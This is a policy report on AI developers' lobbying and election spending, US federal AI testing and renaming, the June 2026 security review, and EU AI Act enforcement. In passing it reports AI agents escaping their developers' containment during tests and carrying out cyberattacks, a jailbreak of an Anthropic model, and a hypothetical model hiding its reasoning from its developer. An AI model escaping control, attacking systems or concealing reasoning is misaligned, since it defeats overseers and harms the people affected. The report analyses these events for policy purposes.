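Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic have both increased theirs quickly.

| Federal lobbying in 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.20 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

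These figures come from press reports of the federal filings. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) covers the first quarter, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) the second, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) the third. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives the half-year totals. Anthropic spent nearly three times as much in the first half of the year as it had a year earlier.

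Older technology companies still spend more. Google regularly reports over $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has reported at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Meta spent the most among large technology companies in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips that developers use, reported $2.15 million in the third quarter. It counts its spending under a tax rule that the two developers don't use, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

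Across the wider industry, the number of organisations lobbying on AI almost doubled in two years, to more than 500 in the first half of 2025, according to a Financial Times analysis described in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. In early 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to a count by the watchdog Issue One reported in Fortune (2026).

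Only some of this money was spent on lobbying about safety standards. In the third quarter, Anthropic lobbied on subjects including children's online safety, chip exports, electricity costs for data centres and Trump's order renaming AI. OpenAI lobbied on issues including copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The companies do not report how much they spent on each subject.

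Companies also don't have to report which clause they wanted. As Exame points out, a company that lists a bill may support one part of it and oppose another. Two companies could both report lobbying on the FRONTIER Act while one asked for a floor and the other for a ceiling. In October, the public learned what Anthropic wanted on preemption because someone leaked its draft bill to Politico.

The federal reports also miss much of the lobbying in the states. Boondoggle's *The Battle Over Big Tech Will Be Won Or Lost* says that lobbying by technology companies rose sharply in California and New York in the second half of 2025.

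The effect of this lobbying is even harder to judge. Kak argues that it has led the government to rely on informal signals to companies rather than enforceable rules. That may be partly true, but Trump and his advisers had their own reasons to oppose regulation, above all competition with China. Anthropic's experience also suggests that lobbying money has limited influence. The company nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, but the administration still restricted its best models in June.

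### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

The companies and their leaders spend far more on elections than on lobbying. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. That is about seven times its spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, run Public First Action and its super PACs. Carson is also the president of ARI and one of the main opponents of preemption. Anthropic funded Public First Action in the same year that the company drafted a bill to preempt state laws.

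Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, helped to devise the group, according to Transformer. The network's spending did not always match OpenAI's position. On 2 June, OpenAI proposed adopting the main rules in New York's RAISE Act nationally. Later that month, a super PAC in the network helped to defeat Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Defensive preemption can explain both actions, since a company can accept a rule from Congress and still want state legislators to hesitate before writing the next one.

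NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results for the two main networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

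Public First outspent Leading the Future in these elections, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was wrong when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these rates are a poor measure of their influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. In March, for example, one of its affiliates spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, a Texas Republican with Trump's endorsement who won his primary outright. Public First spent more on close races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in the general election, Leading the Future's affiliate and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million trying to keep Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, in office, but she lost.

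Defeating Bores may have been a mistake for Leading the Future, which had followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished a few opponents to frighten the rest. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to anger at this kind of spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again.

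Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The Democrats' victory therefore owed little to AI safety money. Anger about data centres probably mattered more, and in an exit poll two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Even so, AI had ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a survey cited by Fortune (2026) in June.

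Winning candidates do not always vote as their donors hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First can be more confident of how Scott Wiener will vote, as he won a House seat after writing SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator.

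National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that preemption will be far less likely in the new Congress, because Democrats generally want a federal floor. For a developer with costs like Cedar's under four state laws, a floor is the worst outcome, so it would now rather Congress did nothing. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future has already pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

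Developers' responses to Trahan's planned federal minimum standard could therefore reveal more about their motives than their conduct so far has. A company that mainly wants relief from state rules should oppose it or quietly let it fail. A company that wants rules to bind its rivals, or is sincerely worried about its own models, should support it even though Massachusetts could still demand more.

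## How the US government's rejection of safety language has affected standards work

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has removed the word "safety" from the names of federal AI bodies, and in September 2026 the president called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax. Government testing of frontier models grew over the same period. Standards work has suffered mainly because the government stopped publishing its results and concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons. The change in language only partly explains this.

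| Date | Language | Action |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump promised to remove "barriers" to American AI leadership | Revoked President Biden's AI order, which made developers report safety-test results to the government |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" | Refused to sign the Paris summit statement |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute became CAISI | Kept the voluntary testing of models |
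| May 2026 | NIST's AI Safety Consortium dropped "safety" from its name | Signed testing agreements with three more developers |
| June 2026 | Trump signed an order on AI "innovation and security" | Set up a voluntary review; made Anthropic suspend two models |
| September 2026 | Trump called AI catastrophe a "hoax" and told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" | Signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies |

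### Testing grew, but publication stopped

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators, but also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory and read the renaming as a move from safety to secure innovation.

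CAISI kept its predecessor's voluntary testing and took on new tasks, such as comparing American systems with those of rival countries and looking for backdoors in foreign models.

The testing has expanded greatly. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published tests of two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It signed agreements that day with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had already renegotiated its earlier ones to fit the administration's priorities. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do without them. Some of the growth reflects how many models companies now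 build, but the administration could have ended the testing if it had wanted to.

The renaming doesn't seem to have reduced CAISI's funding either. The Framework Newsletter (2026) put its funding at roughly $30 million since 2024 and its staff at about 30. That fits the $10 million a year reported in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so the budget has probably stayed flat since Biden was president. The budget is still very small for the amount of testing CAISI now does, and Britain's institute has about eight times as much money.

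CAISI's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention.

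The most serious loss for standards is that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the federal agency that crashes cars into walls, shares the data and then sets national safety standards. AI tests can become standards in a similar way. One group publishes its method, others repeat it and find flaws, and a standards body agrees on a version everyone can use. CAISI's 40 evaluations can warn officials and developers about particular models, but outsiders can't build on the tests without seeing them.

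The new name probably did not cause CAISI's silence. Months after the renaming, in autumn 2025, the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Members of Congress began asking about the silence only in August 2026, after Fall had left and the White House had begun to treat the strongest models as a security problem. Either change could explain the silence. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

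### Official vocabulary

NIST began changing its wording before it renamed the institute. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners in a new agreement. NIST instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

Those partners belonged to the AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises NIST on measurement. It had grown to about 280 members by May 2026, when it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that existing members would have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The consortium now has six task groups, including groups on risks and impacts, chemical and biological security, and "bias and limitations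 of generative tools", although "AI fairness" had disappeared from the partners' agreement a year earlier. It is hard to tell whether the consortium does less than it used to, because NIST has never published records of its meetings or achievements.

The administration itself does not always distinguish safety from security. It promises the rapid deployment of "the best and most secure technology" in its June 2026 order, which does not contain the word "safety". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has almost the same sentence but with "the best and safest tech".

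The switch to "Super Intelligence" could cause more technical trouble because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. For now, the government's new term covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Trump's order of 29 September applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies don't have to revise existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

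If NIST published a guide to containing Super Intelligence, a foreign standards body could not tell from the title whether it covered ordinary chatbots or systems that do not yet exist. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said on 1 December that Congress would use the term only for models at or near superintelligence. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". California and federal documents on the same models will therefore use different terms.

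So far the order has changed labels more than content. NIST updated its main AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order, but the page still describes work on testing, guidelines and standards. Other departments have been less consistent in changing the term, even though Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names.

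The effect would be larger if Congress changed the legal definition of AI, since other federal laws rely on it. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a definition of Super Intelligence and say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI.

### Paris, New Delhi and the network of institutes

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States refused. Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Reuters reported before the summit that the American delegation would not include technical staff from the AI Safety Institute.

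The US refusal to sign the Paris statement is weaker evidence about safety standards than it appears. The statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and it set no tests for models. Britain also refused to sign, even though it had done more than almost any other government to test frontier models. It wanted more practical detail on global governance and thought the statement did too little to address national security.

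Time reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, although it had backed the first. At the New Delhi AI summit that same month, the United States endorsed a declaration focused on access to AI and economic growth. The administration will evidently sign some joint statements on AI, but it has avoided those most closely tied to catastrophic risk.

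The American institute has also stayed in the network of national institutes that compare testing methods. The United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name may have made it easier for the American institute to remain. Little was lost in the change, because "measurement" is a fair description of the members' joint work.

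CAISI's duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation could harm that cooperation more than any name change. Lutnick also told CAISI to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A partner agency that shares a promising test with CAISI has some reason to wonder whether American officials will later argue against making the test compulsory.

### How the June 2026 review works

A security scare led to the administration's main safety measure for new models. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Fortune (2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the head of the National Economic Council, said the government was studying a security review similar to the checks medicines go through before sale.

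The proposal shrank over the next four weeks. Trump called off a widely expected order on 21 May and signed a revised one on 2 June. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to look at a model, and the final version allows 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

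Under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
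2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities and banks can strengthen their defences early.

Suppose Cedar, the hypothetical very large developer from earlier sections, plans to share a covered model with its partners on 1 March 2027. It could give the government access from 30 January. Under the 90-day draft, it could have done so from 1 December 2026. If evaluators discover on 20 February that the model can break into software that runs power stations, they can warn Cedar and suggest that electricity companies get the model first. They cannot make Cedar wait, because the order explicitly bars reading this part as authority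 for a compulsory licence or approval. Cedar could also have skipped the process.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Early access gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model finds. But this timing is less useful for judging the finished product, because the developer may change the model and its safeguards before the public release.

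The order gives CAISI only a small role. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design the review, and NIST's director is one of several officials they consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the review might build on CAISI's existing tests because much of the government's expertise is at CAISI.

Being labeled a security agency has not protected CISA from proposed budget cuts. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts* reports that the administration proposed cutting $385 million and about 867 jobs from the agency in 2027. CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The administration says the cuts will let the agency focus on its core work, which includes defending federal networks, but it has also given CISA a new role in reviewing AI models.

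The classified benchmark also makes standards work harder, because companies don't know what threshold to design to and other countries cannot adopt a test they haven't seen. There are good reasons to keep it secret, since published hacking tasks could help attackers and developers could train their models to pass. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Officials could also publish the method and a few sample tasks while keeping the rest secret.

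### The directive against Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed an order based on voluntary cooperation, the government imposed mandatory restrictions on two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners on 9 June 2026. Faegre Drinker reports that on 12 June, Anthropic said it had received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

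Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging this claim. A useful standard would specify how much extra help a jailbreak must give an attacker, compared with other available models, before a company has to withdraw its product.

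Whether a model's safeguards can withstand misuse is a safety question whatever it is called, so the directive shows that an administration hostile to safety language was still willing to pull a model off the market, and to do so faster than most of the laws Congress is considering would allow. The weakness of using export powers was that the restriction depended on users' nationality, although an American could misuse a jailbreak just as easily.

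Two days before the suspension, Amodei said that any power to block a model should be based on mandatory outside tests for cyber, biological and autonomy risks, according to California Insider. The government instead acted on one reported jailbreak. While the models were still unavailable, Trump said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat. The suspension ended after nearly three weeks.

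In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a separate dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The designation kept Anthropic's products out of defence work. It was probably a stronger signal to other developers than anything Vance said in Paris, because it penalised a company for its own safety rules. However, the Pentagon objected to limits on how the military could use a model, not to testing models for dangerous abilities.

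### What a security label covers

Security evaluators usually ask what an adversary, such as a terrorist or a foreign government, could do with a model, or how they could steal or sabotage it. This approach covers much of what people mean by AI safety, but it is poorly suited to cases where a model causes harm with no adversary involved.

| Topic | CAISI's 2025 mandate | June 2026 review | NIST consortium |
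|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | The only ability it measures | Could fall under testing and evaluation |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Not covered | Has its own group |
| Backdoors in foreign models | Named | Not covered | No dedicated group |
| Loss of control | Not named, but not excluded | Covered only where hacking ability is involved | Could fall under risks and impacts |
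| Biased output | Not named | Not covered | Has its own group |
| Harm to users' mental health | Not named | Not covered | Could fall under risks and impacts |

The June review is the narrowest of the three. A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to examine it.

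Loss of control is the most important topic at risk. CAISI's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and in June 2025 an official could reasonably have said that nobody had demonstrated a model escaping from its developer. That changed with the OpenAI escape of July 2026, which involved more than 17,000 cyberattacks, according to *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). An escape that ends in hacking now fits under a security label, but the earlier warning signs fit less well. For example, a model that hides its reasoning from its developer has not attacked anything yet, but a standard would be most useful at that stage.

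The label can be read more broadly. The FRONTIER Act would put its system under an Under Secretary "for AI Security", yet its list of reportable incidents includes loss of control and models that deceive their developers. The September accord also covers alignment. A programme's scope depends much more on the definitions in its mandate than on its title.

### Signals to companies and Congress

Companies would have found it hard to take a consistent message from Trump in 2026. On 29 July he said "we're looking at controls", though he worried about falling behind China. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’: Trump rejects AI danger warnings*. He signed the accord two weeks later. Crowell & Moring saw it as a move in the opposite direction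 from his June order for the government to scrutinise models before release. On 4 December he said AI "might be too super" at times and "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

The largest developers kept discussing concerns about AI despite Trump's "hoax" posts. That week, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was meeting members of both parties about these concerns, according to Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026). Trump asked why AI companies wanted regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

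Even companies that dislike safety regulation may worry more about abrupt security measures, which they cannot plan for, than about predictable safety rules. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Washington not to fall for "science fiction" fears about AI. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that he also said yes when asked whether he feared the administration might overcorrect.

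In Congress, Trump's opposition to a law on AI developers has probably mattered more than his rejection of safety language. A president who endorsed safety but refused to sign a bill would have had much the same effect. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the alarm in September by suggesting that Trump and the AI executives "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out". That left the matter with the White House, and the result was a voluntary accord.

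### Experiments on framing

Supporters of the security label sometimes argue that it makes people more likely to accept the same rules. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by describing one AI standard as a safety measure to some people and as a security measure to others, though two studies come fairly close.

In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This counts against the claim that talk of extreme risks distracts the public from immediate ones. But the researchers measured worry, not support for a particular standard.

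Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested three messages about competition with China on 2,000 American adults in 2018. One group read that the United States should stay ahead in AI, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read no message. Only the message about the dangers had a clear effect, reducing support for more spending on military AI by about a quarter. Warnings may therefore change opinion more than calls to stay ahead, although the public knew far less about AI in 2018.

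Ordinary polls cannot show whether people respond differently to "AI safety" and "AI security". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having frontier models. That is strong support, but nobody asked a comparable group about AI security.

A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could show everyone the same rule, such as compulsory testing before release, and change only the label. If about half of people support the rule, the number needed in each group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points is

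2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. About 3,100 people would be enough, an ordinary size for a national survey. The officials and legislators who decide what standards bodies work on would be harder to test, and may react differently from voters.

### Did the dismissal backfire?

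Trump's remarks may have pushed others to act. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as "lonely" by late September. UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for urgent action on the day of the "hoax" posts. Leaders from 20 countries published their appeal for common standards a week later, and the Security Council met two days after that.

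Trump and the other governments were more likely all reacting to the same events. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Amodei had called for slower development on 12 September, two days before the posts. A French diplomatic source was already talking about the Security Council meeting on 14 September. Twenty governments rarely agree on a text within a week, so work on the appeal probably began before Trump posted.

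State legislation doesn't fit the theory either. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, when the federal government had an AI Safety Institute and a president who spoke often about AI risk. California, New York and Illinois had all passed their later laws before the "hoax" posts. State legislators have been responding to the lack of a federal statute, which long predates Trump's return to office. Newsom's order on terminology is a clear reaction to Trump, but it sets no safety standard.

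Voters are harder to judge, because the November result cannot separate their reaction to Trump's remarks from their anger about data centres.

### What might have happened otherwise

The effect of dropping safety language is hard to isolate because AI models were rapidly becoming more capable during the same two years, which had a large effect of its own. Platformer describes officials who had "all but sneered" at AI safety in 2025 and began to reconsider in 2026 because of one new model, Mythos. A different president would also have had to respond to Mythos, perhaps with compulsory tests that Congress might still have refused to fund.

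Britain, a partial comparison, renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit, and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. But it kept the institute well funded, and that summer the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, meaning how to make models do what people intend. This suggests that a government can replace "safety" with "security" and still study loss of control. Money and steady political support seem to matter more than the name, though two countries are too few to prove it.

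The clearest American loss resulted from a change in policy, before any of the renaming. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of models trained using more than 10^26 operations to give the government the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no federal rule has replaced that requirement. The AI Safety Institute never had the power to make companies submit to testing, so renaming it CAISI did not take that power away.

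## Whether international standards can work without the United States

An American developer can ignore an international standard that the US government has not accepted, unless another government makes the standard a condition of doing business in its market. The EU has set the most demanding conditions. South Korea's lighter law, in force since January 2026, also puts safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Technical committees, joint testing and talks with China could influence American developers too, but each depends more on American cooperation than these laws do.

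### Selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out. Developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model was trained with at least 10^25 operations, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, but developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

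The Act describes the duties only broadly, so the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office its safety framework and, normally before a model goes on sale, a report on the model's risks. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. CSIS lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These harms can be far smaller than the catastrophic risks defined in the American state laws.

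Most of the large American developers have signed the EU's AI code of practice. The European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was on the list when it first appeared.

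Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the code. It has given up a simple way to show that it complies, and must persuade the Commission by other means. How well the European rules work therefore depends more on how the Commission responds when a company breaks the law than on who has signed the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

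Cedar, the hypothetical very large developer, has revenue of about $13.3 billion a year, so its maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be $400 million. If a fifth of that revenue came from the EU, a ban there would cost Cedar about $220 million a month, and its losses would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months. The Act also applies to Alder, the rich research company with almost no sales, if Alder offers its model in Europe. The FRONTIER Act would exempt Alder from most duties because of its low revenue, while the EU could fine it €15 million, more than twice what it earns in a year.

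The AI Office has few people to do this work. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that it has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The safety team is only slightly larger than CAISI, the American testing centre, which has no power to compel anyone. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

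The hacking incidents of summer 2026 were the office's first serious test. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about them before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the Commission asked both companies for information about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

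The companies have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the EU can act only after a company's containment has failed. Bloomberg's sources suggested a wider reading, in which an escape could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the EU's courts accepted this, the Commission could examine how a company in California tests a model that nobody in Europe has used. If they rejected both readings, the EU would still have considerable power over products, but almost none over dangers that arise during development.

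The US government can also threaten to retaliate when the EU enforces its rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic anyway, but by early December it had not fined a frontier developer under the AI Act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

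### Have companies changed what they do outside Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies that find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. This happens only when the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate European version is too expensive to make. Apple put the EU's required charging port on iPhones worldwide in 2023 because a second production line wasn't worth the cost. But it opened iPhones to rival app stores only in the EU in 2024, because it can turn that feature on by country.

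AI rules are a similar mixture.

| Duty | Could a developer do it for Europe alone? | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Not easily, because the same model usually goes on sale everywhere | Several leading developers did so before the code existed |
| Protect model weights | No, because a thief could steal any copy | Company frameworks covered this before the code existed |
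| Write a safety framework | Yes, but most of it would describe worldwide practice | Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, Google in 2024 |
| Report risks and incidents to the AI Office | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission last summer |
| Offer the product at all | Yes | Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024 |

The duties that matter most for safety are the hardest to confine to Europe, so they should produce a strong Brussels effect. But companies had adopted the main ones before the EU's code came into force, so the code cannot have originally caused them to do so. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model. It notes that President Biden's October 2023 order came first, and that the order's use of a compute threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Largely the same companies, academics and campaigners then worked on the European and American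 rules. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and later chaired a working group on the EU's code.

CSIS calls this coevolution, which better describes how the texts came to resemble each other. But that doesn't settle whether European law has changed what companies do. A company might have promised in 2023 to test its models and begun to do it properly only when it faced a fine. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, graded seven developers in 2025 and found that only three reported substantive testing for risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. If a repeat of the exercise found more, Europe might deserve some credit. However, California's SB 53 took effect in the same period, so the count alone could not separate the effects of the two laws.

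Outside evaluation would be a better test, because the EU's code requires it, with exceptions, while California and New York do not. If developers that sell in Europe began hiring independent evaluators for every new model, and developers that stay out of Europe did not, the code would be the likely reason. For now this is hard to observe, because companies send their full risk reports to the AI Office privately and have to publish summaries only in some cases.

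OpenAI has shown some interest in a single set of rules. In 2025 it asked California to accept the EU's code in place of state requirements. Had California agreed, a European document would have determined an American company's legal duties in the United States without any federal decision. OpenAI was trying to avoid extra state rules, so the request suggests that it expected a Californian law to be more burdensome than the code. The evidence so far is that Europe has given legal force to commitments the leading developers had already made. That is valuable when a company is tempted to break its commitments, but it falls short of the Brussels effect that Bradford described.

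### The committees that write technical standards

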